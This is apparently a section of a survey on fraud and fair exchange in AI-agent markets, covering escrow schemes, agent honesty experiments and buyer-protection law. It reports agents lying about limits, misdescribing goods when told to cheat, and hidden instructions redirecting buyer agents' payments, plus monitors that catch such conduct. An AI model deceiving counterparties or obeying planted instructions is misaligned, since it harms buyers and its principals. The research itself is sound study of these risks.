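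### Deposits from both sides

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, rely on deposits instead of elaborate proofs. The seller opens a contract that states the price and the hash of the good, and pays a deposit into it. The buyer pays in the price and a deposit of its own. The seller sends the encrypted good privately, and the buyer either accepts it or complains by forwarding what it received to the contract. The contract then compares hashes to determine who lied and destroys that party's deposit.

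Suppose both deposits are $60 and, for the moment, that the contract can recognise good translations. After costs, the two sides end up with:

| Seller sends | Retailer's response | Seller | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good files | Accepts | +$50 | +$50 |
| Good files | Complains falsely | +$50 | −$10 |
| Good files | Never answers | −$210 | −$10 |
| Wrong files | Complains | −$80 | $0 |
| Wrong files | Accepts | +$180 | −$200 |
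| Unreadable data | Complains | −$60 | −$260 |
| Unreadable data | Accepts | +$200 | −$200 |

The retailer moves last. If it has good files, accepting them leaves it $60 better off than complaining or staying silent, because accepting gets its deposit back. Without a deposit, all three choices would leave it equally well off, and the seller would depend on its goodwill. If the retailer has the wrong files, it does better to complain. The seller can work this out in advance, so it sends good files and gains $50 rather than sending wrong ones and losing $80. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium, for any deposits above zero.

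The last two rows are a problem for that conclusion. If the seller sends data that nobody can decrypt and the buyer complains, the contract can't determine which side produced the data, so it destroys both deposits and the payment. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari assume that an honest buyer would still complain. But their rules also let the buyer accept the data and get its $60 back. A self-interested retailer would therefore accept, and a seller that expected this would send unusable data and keep $200. One fix is for the seller to register a signed hash of the encrypted delivery with the contract, as FairSwap's sellers do in effect, so that the contract can check whether the data came from the seller.

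The method also requires the buyer to know the hash of the right good before the trade. That is possible for published software, but nobody can compute the hash of a translation that doesn't exist yet.

### What x402 does with the risk

Most payments between agents today have no escrow. In the ordinary x402 sequence, as Li and colleagues describe it, the seller's server asks the facilitator to check the signed payment, does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment, and only then sends the result. Because the seller works before it is paid, it collects nothing if its server crashes before settlement. A dishonest seller can also settle the payment and then withhold the result, since the buyer pays before receiving it.

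Sun and colleagues ran the standard x402 software on a private test network and deliberately made it fail. In both tests where settlement failed, the service had already completed a request nobody paid for. Making the buyer pay first prevented this, but in both tests where the service then failed, the buyer paid and got nothing, and retrying didn't help. They also found that a payment for one item could buy a different item at the same price, until they tied each payment to a particular request. The tests show that changing the order of payment only moves the loss from one side to the other, but the cases are too few and too deliberately hostile to show how often these failures happen.

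Coinbase's documentation still describes escrow as something a future specification could add, but on 13 May 2026 the x402 project merged a scheme called authCapture, submitted by A1igator (2026) in *Add authCapture scheme specification*. It works like a hotel's hold on a credit card. The buyer authorises a maximum amount, the contract holds it, and a named party later "captures" it for the seller or cancels the hold. If nobody captures the money in time, the buyer can reclaim it. *Scheme: authCapture* also allows a version that pays the seller at once and permits refunds later.

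The proposal's reviewers asked how a buyer would claim a refund and who would decide. One suggested letting the facilitator decide. A1igator objected that this would require heavy trust in facilitators, which x402 was meant to avoid, and preferred to let the parties choose an arbiter or a contract. The scheme therefore specifies how to hold the money but not who decides where it goes.

Boson Protocol's *x402 escrow stack* holds the buyer's money until the buyer redeems the purchase or a dispute ends. The Machine Payments Protocol lets a buyer lock up one sum and draw on it for many small purchases. Mao and colleagues consider it the most mature of the agent payment protocols they reviewed. When they wrote, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX had announced escrow for agents but not delivered it.

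Reliable figures on escrow use are hard to find. Hodge and Visa don't separate escrowed payments from direct ones in their published totals. Xiong and colleagues found 669 feedback records on Base that cite an x402 payment, and traced a concentration among them to a single escrow contract, which Virtuals Protocol uses for every job. Since they flagged over 90% of the payment-backed reports on Base as probable Sybils, these records may not reflect much real trade.

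### ERC-8183 and its evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) limits who can move the money in a job. The retailer's agent, as client, names the evaluator and sets a deadline. Once it has paid in the $200, it can't withdraw the money. The seller, as provider, submits a reference to its work, such as a hash, and from then on only the evaluator can release the payment or return it. If the evaluator does neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a full refund. Neither side can appeal a payment or a refund.

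The client may name itself as evaluator, which is fast and cheap but lets it reject good translations and keep both the files and the $200. An outside evaluator takes that decision away from the client, but the seller may secretly control the evaluator. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion thread pointed out that the record of such a job looks normal. Since the client names the evaluator, this fraud works only if the client accepts the seller's suggestion or picks carelessly from a list.

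Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread asked why a satisfied client can't release the money itself. The standard allows something close to that, because the evaluator can be a program that pays the seller as soon as the client approves and calls in a judge only if the client doesn't. This would amount to Asokan's optimistic exchange.

Sun and colleagues tested the escrow on jobs that a program can check exactly, in this case computing a document's hash. They first used an ordinary evaluator, which they scripted to judge wrongly or not respond in some cases. The escrow paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. Replacing the evaluator's opinion with an automatic check stopped payment for bad submissions, but half the good ones still went unpaid because nobody ran the check. When they let the provider run it, the escrow paid for all 16 good submissions. A provider therefore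 needs both a correct test and a way to ensure that somebody runs it before the deadline.

For most work, the evaluator is the hard part. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, a post by the operator of a job market for agents, says a basic contract takes a weekend to build, while the evaluator took months. The operator ended up with three kinds of evaluator: fixed rules, an AI coordinator, and a group of key holders as a fallback.

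### What escrow costs, and how it can go wrong

Waiting for payment strains sellers' cash, much as stakes do. A translation agency with 1,000 open orders would need $150,000 to pay its translators while it waited. Deposits add to the strain. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow for physical goods in which the seller locks up twice the price, which would be $400 on this order and $400,000 on a thousand like it. A1igator argues similarly on merchants' behalf that a seller with few refunds could cover them itself and gains nothing from having its income frozen.

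Holding the money can cost too much when the payment is small. An ERC-8183 job takes at least five steps on the blockchain, from opening it to releasing the money. If each step cost a tenth of a cent, together they would take about 2% of an average 26-cent x402 payment, which is bearable. But an evaluator charging 5 cents would take another 19%. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) points out that the classic fair-exchange designs ignored the cost of calling in the third party. For a 26-cent purchase, it is usually better to accept the occasional loss and stop buying from the seller who caused it, or to put many purchases under a single deposit.

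Whoever can refuse to release the money can also demand a share of it. Once the seller has spent $150 on good translations, an ERC-8183 evaluator could ask for $100 to approve them, and the seller would be better off paying than letting the money go back to the retailer. The retailer has the same power under the two-deposit scheme. If it stays silent, it loses $60 and the seller loses $260. A retailer that cares only about money wouldn't carry out the threat, but its owner could program an agent to do so and show the seller the program. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover parties willing to lose money to hurt the other side, and suggest that larger deposits might help. A larger buyer's deposit makes the threat more expensive to carry out, but a larger seller's deposit makes it more effective because the seller has more to lose.

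A contract could instead release the money automatically if the buyer stays silent. The buyer could then no longer threaten to withhold payment by not responding, but a retailer buying goods would pay for whatever arrived if its agent was offline that week. Either the buyer or the seller has to bear the risk of a missed response, and ERC-8183 puts it on the seller.

Errors in the contract may be impossible to undo. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code shared by many wallets made by the company Parity, permanently freezing more than 500,000 ether. The ERC-8183 specification requires the client to state the price it expects when it pays, so that the seller can't change it at the last moment. The published reference code omits this check and lets the seller set the price until the client pays. A seller could agree to $200 and raise the price to $2,000 just before payment, and the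 contract would take the larger sum if the retailer's agent had authorized it to draw that much. An administrator can also replace the reference code after deployment, so users have to trust the administrator.

Formal proofs can rule out some errors. The Coq paper proves that its escrow pays out correctly, but the proof assumes that both sides complete the trade. One developer who announced an early working version in the *ERC-8183* thread advised users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until outsiders had audited the code, a limit that would rule out the translation order.

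### When a program can release the money, and when it takes a judge

Automatic release suits goods that a program can test completely, such as a file with a known hash, a sorted list, a solved puzzle, or a transfer of digital tokens. It also suits software when passing an agreed set of tests is all the buyer wants. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari would extend the method to physical goods by selling the digital key to a locked box, but someone trustworthy has to check the contents before the box is locked.

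Sun and colleagues had eight language models compute document hashes and submit them. All 64 calculations were correct, but only 55 answers were in the required format. A strict program would have withheld payment for the other nine.

Translations, designs and advice need a judge, and escrow will carry out the judge's decision even if it is wrong. Sun and colleagues passed 3,840 verdicts from language-model judges through the ERC-8183 escrow, which executed all of them, including the mistaken ones.

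A mixed order can use both methods. A program could confirm that the retailer has received 1,000 files in Polish with the right product codes and release part of the price at once, leaving the rest for a judge who reads a sample. The automatic payment should be no more than $20, because that is what it costs to produce fluent gibberish that would pass the program's test. A fraudster would profit from any larger payment even if the judge caught every fraud. For the second review, the retailer could hold back $40, the amount the seller saves by skipping it. But the finished text doesn't show whether the review took place, so the judge would have to rely on the seller's own records.

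## Building agents that are honest and hard to fool

Escrow pays out even when the verdict is mistaken, and a mandate allows any bad purchase within its price limit. Either outcome can depend on how well a language model judges what the seller writes. Some AI developers would therefore build the protection into the agent itself. An agent reads every message, so it can respond to a lie that no protocol designer anticipated. AP2 has no standard constraint for a second review, but the retailer's agent can ask the seller who will do the review, notice that the answer mentions only university degrees, and ask again.

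Honest agents could also make deals that self-interested ones miss. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal between self-interested parties with private limits, but two agents that always stated their limits truthfully could make all of them. However, the retailer controls only its own agent, and if that agent reveals its $250 limit to a dishonest seller, it will probably pay $250. A buyer can adopt scepticism without the seller's cooperation.

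Even well-designed rules work only with suitable agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy worked almost perfectly for one model and barely at all for another.

### How honestly agents bargain

The grocery-bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the six-round midpoint game described earlier and measured honesty as well as prices. Agents that failed to reach a deal gained nothing. The ten goods, which included rice, soap and tuna, had reservation prices between $0.60 and $5.00.

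The experiment had four information conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Every model played 320 games against itself, with eight trials for each good in each condition.

GPT-5.2, a language model that had access to both limits, then graded the conversations in which at least one side lacked information. On its honesty scale, 0 meant lying outright about one's own limit, 1 meant misleading without technically lying, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant helping the other side even at one's own expense. On its credulity scale, 0 meant ignoring or disputing everything, 2 meant assessing claims critically, and 4 meant trusting the other side against one's own interest. The table shows the two conditions in which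 only one side had access to both limits.

| Model | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller | Share of the gain taken by uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 70% / 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 69% / 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 66% / 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 59% / 67% |
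| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 58% / 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that informed agents usually misled without lying outright, though a mixture of lies and silence could produce the same averages. Some did lie. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent sold a loaf of bread for $2.30 after telling the buyer it couldn't go lower, although it could have got only $1.32 for the loaf elsewhere.

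That is a bluff about a reservation price. Such bluffs are lawful in most places, and the honesty scale measures only them. The goods had no defects to conceal, so a score near 1 doesn't show that an agent would sell worthless translations. The bread seller came closer to misrepresentation when it wrote that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues count this as a false statement about cost, but the agent's instructions defined its $1.32 limit as the price it could get elsewhere, not as what the loaf cost to bake.

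In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied false statements about goods. They simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents that listed items, negotiated and rated one another for 30 days. They then ran copies of each market for another week, with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. The agents' ordinary instructions told them to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully.

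Under those instructions, the tested agents tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times in 15 simulated weeks. They were much worse at keeping track of what they had promised. All five models tried to sell the same item to several buyers, 71 times in total. Of all the sales that tested sellers agreed to, 15.4% went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or worse than described. A buyer who pays for a missing tablet loses the same amount whether the seller's agent was careless or dishonest, but carelessness is easier to fix. The simulated platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and a few lines of ordinary code would do that.

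### When the owner wants profit, or fraud

Wang and colleagues then put the agents under pressure. They told each one to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three, without asking it to break any rules. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and the number that ended in a completed sale rose from 58 to 95. In a third set of runs, they told the agents to take money from other traders by such means as listing items they didn't own. The models responded very differently:

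| Model | Bad sales, ordinary instructions | Bad sales, told to cheat | Attempts to overstate condition, told to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% | 677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% | 102 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% | 272 |

A sale counts as bad here if the platform recorded it as complete but the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed. GPT-5.5 overstated the condition of items no more often when told to cheat than under ordinary instructions, so a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such an order. GPT-5.4-mini tried to list items it didn't own 22 times under both sets of instructions, although its results in the table look almost as good.

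The differences between models are a problem for anyone who relies on the seller's agent to be honest. A fraudulent translation seller would avoid GPT-5.5 and choose a model that does what it is told. Even if every commercial developer trained its models to refuse, the seller could still download an open model such as GPT-OSS-120B and retrain it. A model's trained honesty therefore mainly protects buyers from sellers who never meant to cheat or wouldn't bother to switch models. Telling a merchant's agent to be honest has the same weakness, since the merchant writes the instructions.

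An owner can also make an agent less honest without ordering it to lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was the agent's share of the gain from the deal, or nothing if the deal failed. They used two training methods and tested the trained agents against untrained opponents.

A model trained as a buyer pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gain, while its honesty fell by about 0.35 points on the 0-to-4 scale. A model trained as a seller pushed prices up by 35% or 47% of the gain, depending on the method, and its honesty fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. With the harsher method, the average price ended up above the buyer's limit. On the translation order, where the seller's cost is $150 and the retailer's limit is $250, that average would be about $252.50, so the retailer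 would have done better not to trade. The trained sellers' rate of closing deals also fell, by 13 or 28 percentage points.

Training a single model as both buyer and seller didn't teach it to compromise fairly with itself. When only the buyer knew both limits, two copies of one such model realised 83% of the possible gains, down from 90% before training. The largest loss of total gains, 14 percentage points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit.

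The training changed the offers more than the wording. In one sale between two copies of the trained model, the seller wrote politely about finding an agreeable deal and asked $7.00 for salt from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. They settled on $6.50. A monitor for dishonest language would have found little to flag in that message, but ordinary code that blocked payments above $6.17 would have stopped the purchase. The training results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown.

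### How easily agents are fooled

In the grocery experiment, the uninformed agents were mildly credulous when the other side knew more, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69. They were more sceptical when neither side knew the other's limit, scoring between 1.44 and 2.05. Yet the credulous, uninformed agents took 58% to 70% of the gain.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which an opening number pulls the final price towards it even if it conveys no information. On their account, the informed side's misleading claims weren't believable enough to move the price, but the uninformed side's opening offer made no claim to dispute, and the informed side gradually conceded towards it.

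There may be a simpler reason. If the seller of the translations knows that the retailer's limit is $250, it has no reason to ask for more, while a seller that knows only that the limit is between $200 and $300 may well open at $300. Knowing the other side's limit could therefore lead an agent to make a more moderate first offer. The agents chose their own opening offers, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from anchoring.

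On either account, gullible agents lost little in these games because they could compare any price with their own limits. They had no similar way to judge the quality of a translation. A retailer's agent may pay $20 too much if it believes a false story about the seller's costs, but it may lose the whole $200 if it believes one about the reviewers.

The credulity scores are also open to doubt. GPT-5.2 assigned them and was one of the five negotiators, so it graded its own conversations. Its scale combined trust with generosity, giving the top score to an agent that was both very trusting and very helpful, so an agent that conceded out of politeness could seem gullible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues created scenarios with goods worth up to $10,000 but used only the cheapest group in these comparisons, and a buyer has little reason to investigate a seller of $2 soap.

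*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examined whether buyers' agents believe what businesses say about themselves. In its simulated markets, customers' agents dealt with agents for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards and certificates, false claims of having many satisfied customers, or frightening claims about competitors. Others contained hidden instructions telling the customer's agent which business to choose.

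Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, typically giving manipulative businesses fewer than one of three possible payments. The strongest hidden instructions did affect Gemini in the restaurant market. The paper reports an average of 1.6 payments in that case but describes it as a drop, so it is unclear whether the manipulator or its rivals received them.

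GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. Ordinary sales tricks also brought manipulators more money from these models. Fake credentials and invented popularity worked particularly well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Agents in the simulated market couldn't look up an award, so the tests show only whether an agent discounts a claim it can't verify.

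Every model had a strong bias towards the first offer it received. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). This bias favours dishonest sellers, because a seller that plans to deliver gibberish can reply at once, while an honest translation agency has to read the order and check whether its reviewers are free. The buyer's software could remove the advantage by collecting offers until a deadline and only then showing them to the model, in random order.

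Customers also did worse when they had more choice. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100 in a market with 300 restaurants, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. A seller that floods a search with invented competitors might therefore harm buyers even if no buyer chooses one.

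Nobody appears to have published results from the same manipulation tests on newer models. Wang and colleagues used newer models in their second-hand markets, where 14% of the purchases that tested buyers completed involved an item that the seller had misdescribed, didn't own or had promised to someone else. The figure rose to 19% when the buyers had deadlines. These figures are a poor measure of gullibility because a buyer who inspected an item received the quality value stored with its listing, which would not necessarily expose a false description.

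### Losing without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that a principal may not notice when its agent is a poor negotiator, and so may not replace it. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each agent had a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

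Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three simulated ones with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus agents each completed about two more deals than agents running Haiku, a weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so these differences came to about 13% and 12%. Some gaps were much wider, as when an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a Haiku agent got $38 for it from the same buyer.

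The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 and deals by Opus agents at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Owners also couldn't make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain aggressively, which had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

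Project Deal provides much less evidence about fraud. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and they were spending money from their employer. They would hand over the goods in person, so the buyer could see at once if the snowboard was broken, and they would see each other again at work. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially adversarial. Even so, while arranging a day out with another employee's dog, one agent falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody gained from this, but an agent selling translations could likewise invent a reviewer without being told to lie.

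### Suspicion that changes nothing

Spotting a dishonest counterparty helps an agent only if it then acts differently. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, separated detecting dishonesty from acting on it. Five agents negotiated the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and a proposal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly tried to prevent any agreement and disguised its obstruction as hard bargaining. The same five agents played 20 games in a row. After each game, they scored how much they trusted one another and carried only those scores into the next.

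The agents produced the scores by reporting good and bad behaviour to the Beta formula used in reputation systems, filling in a fixed list of measures, or choosing their own criteria. In the main setting, with two stubborn and two flexible honest parties, all three methods identified the obstructor in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. The Beta formula was the most reliable. Each of the other two methods worked well for one of the two main models and less well for the other.

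Yet giving agents their trust scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. Explicit instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting did help one model, Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with one stubborn and three flexible parties, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust scores to as much as 68.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's best result was a rise from 36.5% to 52.5% in the same setting. It didn't improve significantly in the main setting, although it often identified the obstructor more accurately than Grok did.

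Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of accurate scores the trust–agreement gap. To estimate it, they gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had formed. In the setting with one stubborn party, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores. Better use of the same information therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Agents that received random scores with the same instructions showed no significant gain, so guidance alone was not enough.

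The agents' private reasoning shows that many games failed because an honest but stubborn agent joined the obstructor in rejecting an acceptable proposal. The honest agent usually knew whom to distrust, but hardly ever realised that its own vote was decisive because the obstructor was certain to vote no. The experiment had only one obstructor, which couldn't return under a new name, and it tested obstruction rather than fraud. Still, a retailer's agent could make a similar mistake by giving a seller a low score and then buying from it because the price is good.

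*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest owner controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while dishonest sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference systematically. The dishonest sellers received less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and between 10% and 17% when there were nine. With nine, buyers also made about six bids per round instead of ten.

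A more suspicious set-up for the buyer's agent, called the Skeptical Guardian, reduced buyers' heavy losses until they nearly broke even. That is a large improvement, but they would have done about as well by staying out of the market.

### Evidence, lookups and monitors

An agent that doubts a claim can ask the seller for evidence. As with the association's certificate, if half of all sellers are honest, a $200 order breaks even only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from an honest seller as from a cheat. Two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to come from an honest seller as from a cheat, would also be enough.

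A log of the reviewer's corrections is weak evidence that a translation was reviewed. A dishonest seller can use a language model to write a convincing log in seconds, so honest and dishonest sellers would both send one. The buyer's agent learns more by looking up the seller's reviewers in the translators' association's register. It needs to find the register's address independently, because a link from the seller may lead to a fake copy.

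Wang and colleagues calculated how much reliable inspections would reduce the profits of fraud. In their simulation, telling agents to cheat raised average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. The researchers then assumed that every buyer who inspected an item would discover if it was missing or overstated, and would refuse it. This would have stopped 356 of the 370 bad sales. The other 14 were all shipped goods that the buyer hadn't inspected. Agents told to cheat would then have earned $18.18 a week and agents with ordinary instructions $17.65, which reduces the gain from cheating from $13 to 53 cents. This is the best case, because real inspections miss things.

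The buyer can also have a second program watch the conversation. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a used car offered at $12,600. The seller's agent knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, but had instructions to hide this. The buyer's agent knew only the mileage, the asking price and a published valuation of roughly $11,000 to $12,500. A small language model compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages and warned the buyer when they conflicted.

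When a mid-sized model bought from a larger one, the monitor raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8% to 41%. Telling the seller about the monitor raised the share to 56% but didn't make the seller more honest. The number of warnings went from 103 to 109 in 100 negotiations. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 warnings by hand and found 50 correct.

How much a warning helped depended on which model received it. The smallest buyer model still bought the car from the large seller more than half the time. When the large model played both buyer and seller, only about 13% of monitored negotiations ended in a bad deal for the buyer. Many buyers that went through with the purchase got a somewhat lower price but still paid far more than a car with a failing transmission was worth.

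The test made the monitor's job easier by letting it read the seller's private reasoning, which a real seller has no reason to share with its customers. A seller could run its agent on attested hardware that passes the reasoning only to a monitor, but the sellers most worth monitoring would be the least likely to agree. Every seller in the experiment was hiding the same defect, so the results don't show how often the monitor would accuse an honest seller.

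A monitor on the buyer's side could watch the buyer's own agent instead. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, adapted this approach from payment fraud detection. Just before the agent acts, their program scores the whole interaction using 42 measurements, such as how many risky actions the agent has recently taken and whether it is sending data to a new recipient. In their tests, the program stopped 92% of attacks, compared with 77% for a model that read the last three turns and 15% for one that read one message at a time. Each check took under five milliseconds, about a ninth of the time the language-model detectors took.

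The 15% figure may understate how well single-message screening works in general, because Yu and colleagues generated the conversations from templates and deliberately spread the signs of an attack over several turns. Even so, a crude keyword filter stopped 68% of the attacks. Several of their measurements also target patterns they had built into the attacks. Most of the attacks tried to trick an agent into reading private files and sending them out, so the results may not apply to a seller who lies about reviewers.

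False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real market. Half of the test conversations were attacks, and about one alarm in ten was false. If half of the individual checks also involved attacks, the program wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a market where only one check in 100 involved an attack would see about eleven false alarms for every real one. Yu and colleagues also allow the agent to pause and ask for confirmation, as a middle response. That is reasonable for a $200 translation order but impractical for 26-cent payments if a person has to approve each one.

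## Making someone answer for the loss

Even a sceptical agent will sometimes buy from a cheat, and somebody then has to bear the $200 loss. Supporters of liability would make whoever could most easily have prevented the fraud pay for it, because that gives them a reason to prevent it. eBay already refunds cheated buyers, card companies reverse payments, and courts hold firms to what their software tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund rules. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

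### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Suppose 5% of translation orders are frauds, so the retailer expects to lose $10 per order. Investigating a seller would cost the retailer $6 and catch half the frauds, saving only $5, so it doesn't investigate. A marketplace could inspect the same seller once for $60, spread that over 50 orders, and catch three-quarters of the frauds. If the retailer bears the loss, nobody checks and fraud costs $10 per order. If the marketplace has to refund the retailer, it inspects, and the total falls to $3.70 per order, with $1.20 for the inspection and $2.50 for the remaining frauds.

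If the retailer and the marketplace could bargain at no cost, the law wouldn't need to decide which of them bears the loss. The retailer would pay the marketplace to inspect, or use another that offered a guarantee. Some marketplaces offer guarantees voluntarily. The argument for a legal rule is strongest where buyers can't easily compare guarantees or don't think about fraud until it happens.

A refund alone doesn't deter a dishonest seller. If the marketplace refunds the retailer from its own funds and never recovers the money, the seller still makes $180. Fraud falls only if the marketplace responds to its loss by screening sellers, holding back their earnings or barring them.

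The main objection to full compensation is that it makes buyers careless. Suppose that, after the marketplace's inspection, the retailer's agent could pay 25 cents to look up the seller's reviewers and catch 40% of the remaining frauds. That would save $1 per order, but with a full refund the whole saving goes to the marketplace, so the agent has no reason to look. If the retailer had to bear the first $50 of any loss, the lookup would save it 25 cents, just enough to cover the fee. Many compensation schemes have an excess of this kind. Similarly, a developer whose customers always get their money back from a bank has less reason to spend money on making its agent resist prompt injection.

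### What a guarantee did on eBay

In 2010, eBay began promising US buyers their money back, including postage, if an item didn't arrive or didn't match its description. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Zeqian Shen and Neel Sundaresan found in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) that the guarantee improved sellers' quality, partly because sellers who stayed behaved better and partly because poor sellers left at a higher rate. Hui and colleagues estimated that it increased total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%.

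The guarantee also reduced the premium that buyers paid to sellers with eBay's badge for good service. Buyers seem to have paid less attention to reputation once eBay covered their losses, as the objection about carelessness predicts. On these estimates, though, sellers' better conduct more than outweighed this effect. A smaller premium also helps honest newcomers, who don't have the badge yet.

The study compares eBay before and after the change, so other changes on the site could account for part of the effect. eBay also knew who its sellers were and could make them reimburse it for refunds. The operator of a guarantee on a network of anonymous wallets would pay the same refunds but couldn't collect from the sellers, so the 2.9% doesn't predict the effect in agent markets.

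### No authority, or authority and a lie

The rules on payments mostly depend on whether the payer authorised the payment, and most legal protection is for payers who did not. If a thief copies the retailer's password and orders translations, the payment is unauthorised because nobody at the retailer agreed to it. But if the purchasing manager tells her agent to buy translations, and the seller persuades the agent to pay by lying about its reviewers, the payment is authorised despite the fraud, because she authorised the agent and the agent authorised the payment.

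For bank transfers and debit cards in the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they promptly report a stolen card or password. The rule doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, even if that person exceeded their instructions. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If the same reasoning applies to software, a consumer bears the loss when their agent overspends or is deceived.

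Credit cards offer buyers more protection. Federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets consumers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed. The card networks' chargeback rules cover similar complaints and extend to business cards. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes the $200 back from the seller's payment processor, which takes it from the seller. If the seller has vanished, the processor loses the money. Processors therefore vet merchants and sometimes hold back part of the merchants' income, much as Calabresi would want.

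The United Kingdom has gone further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and a bank may deduct up to £100. The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank each pay half, which gives banks a reason not to open accounts for fraudsters. The scheme doesn't cover customers who were grossly negligent or disputes with a genuine supplier over poor work. A genuine translation agency that delivered gibberish could therefore argue that the dispute belongs in the civil courts.

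European Union negotiators agreed on a new payment services regulation in November 2025. Payment providers would have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the provider, and to treat a payment that a fraudster started or altered as unauthorised. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay the providers. These rules would not apply to a seller that lies about its own reviewers.

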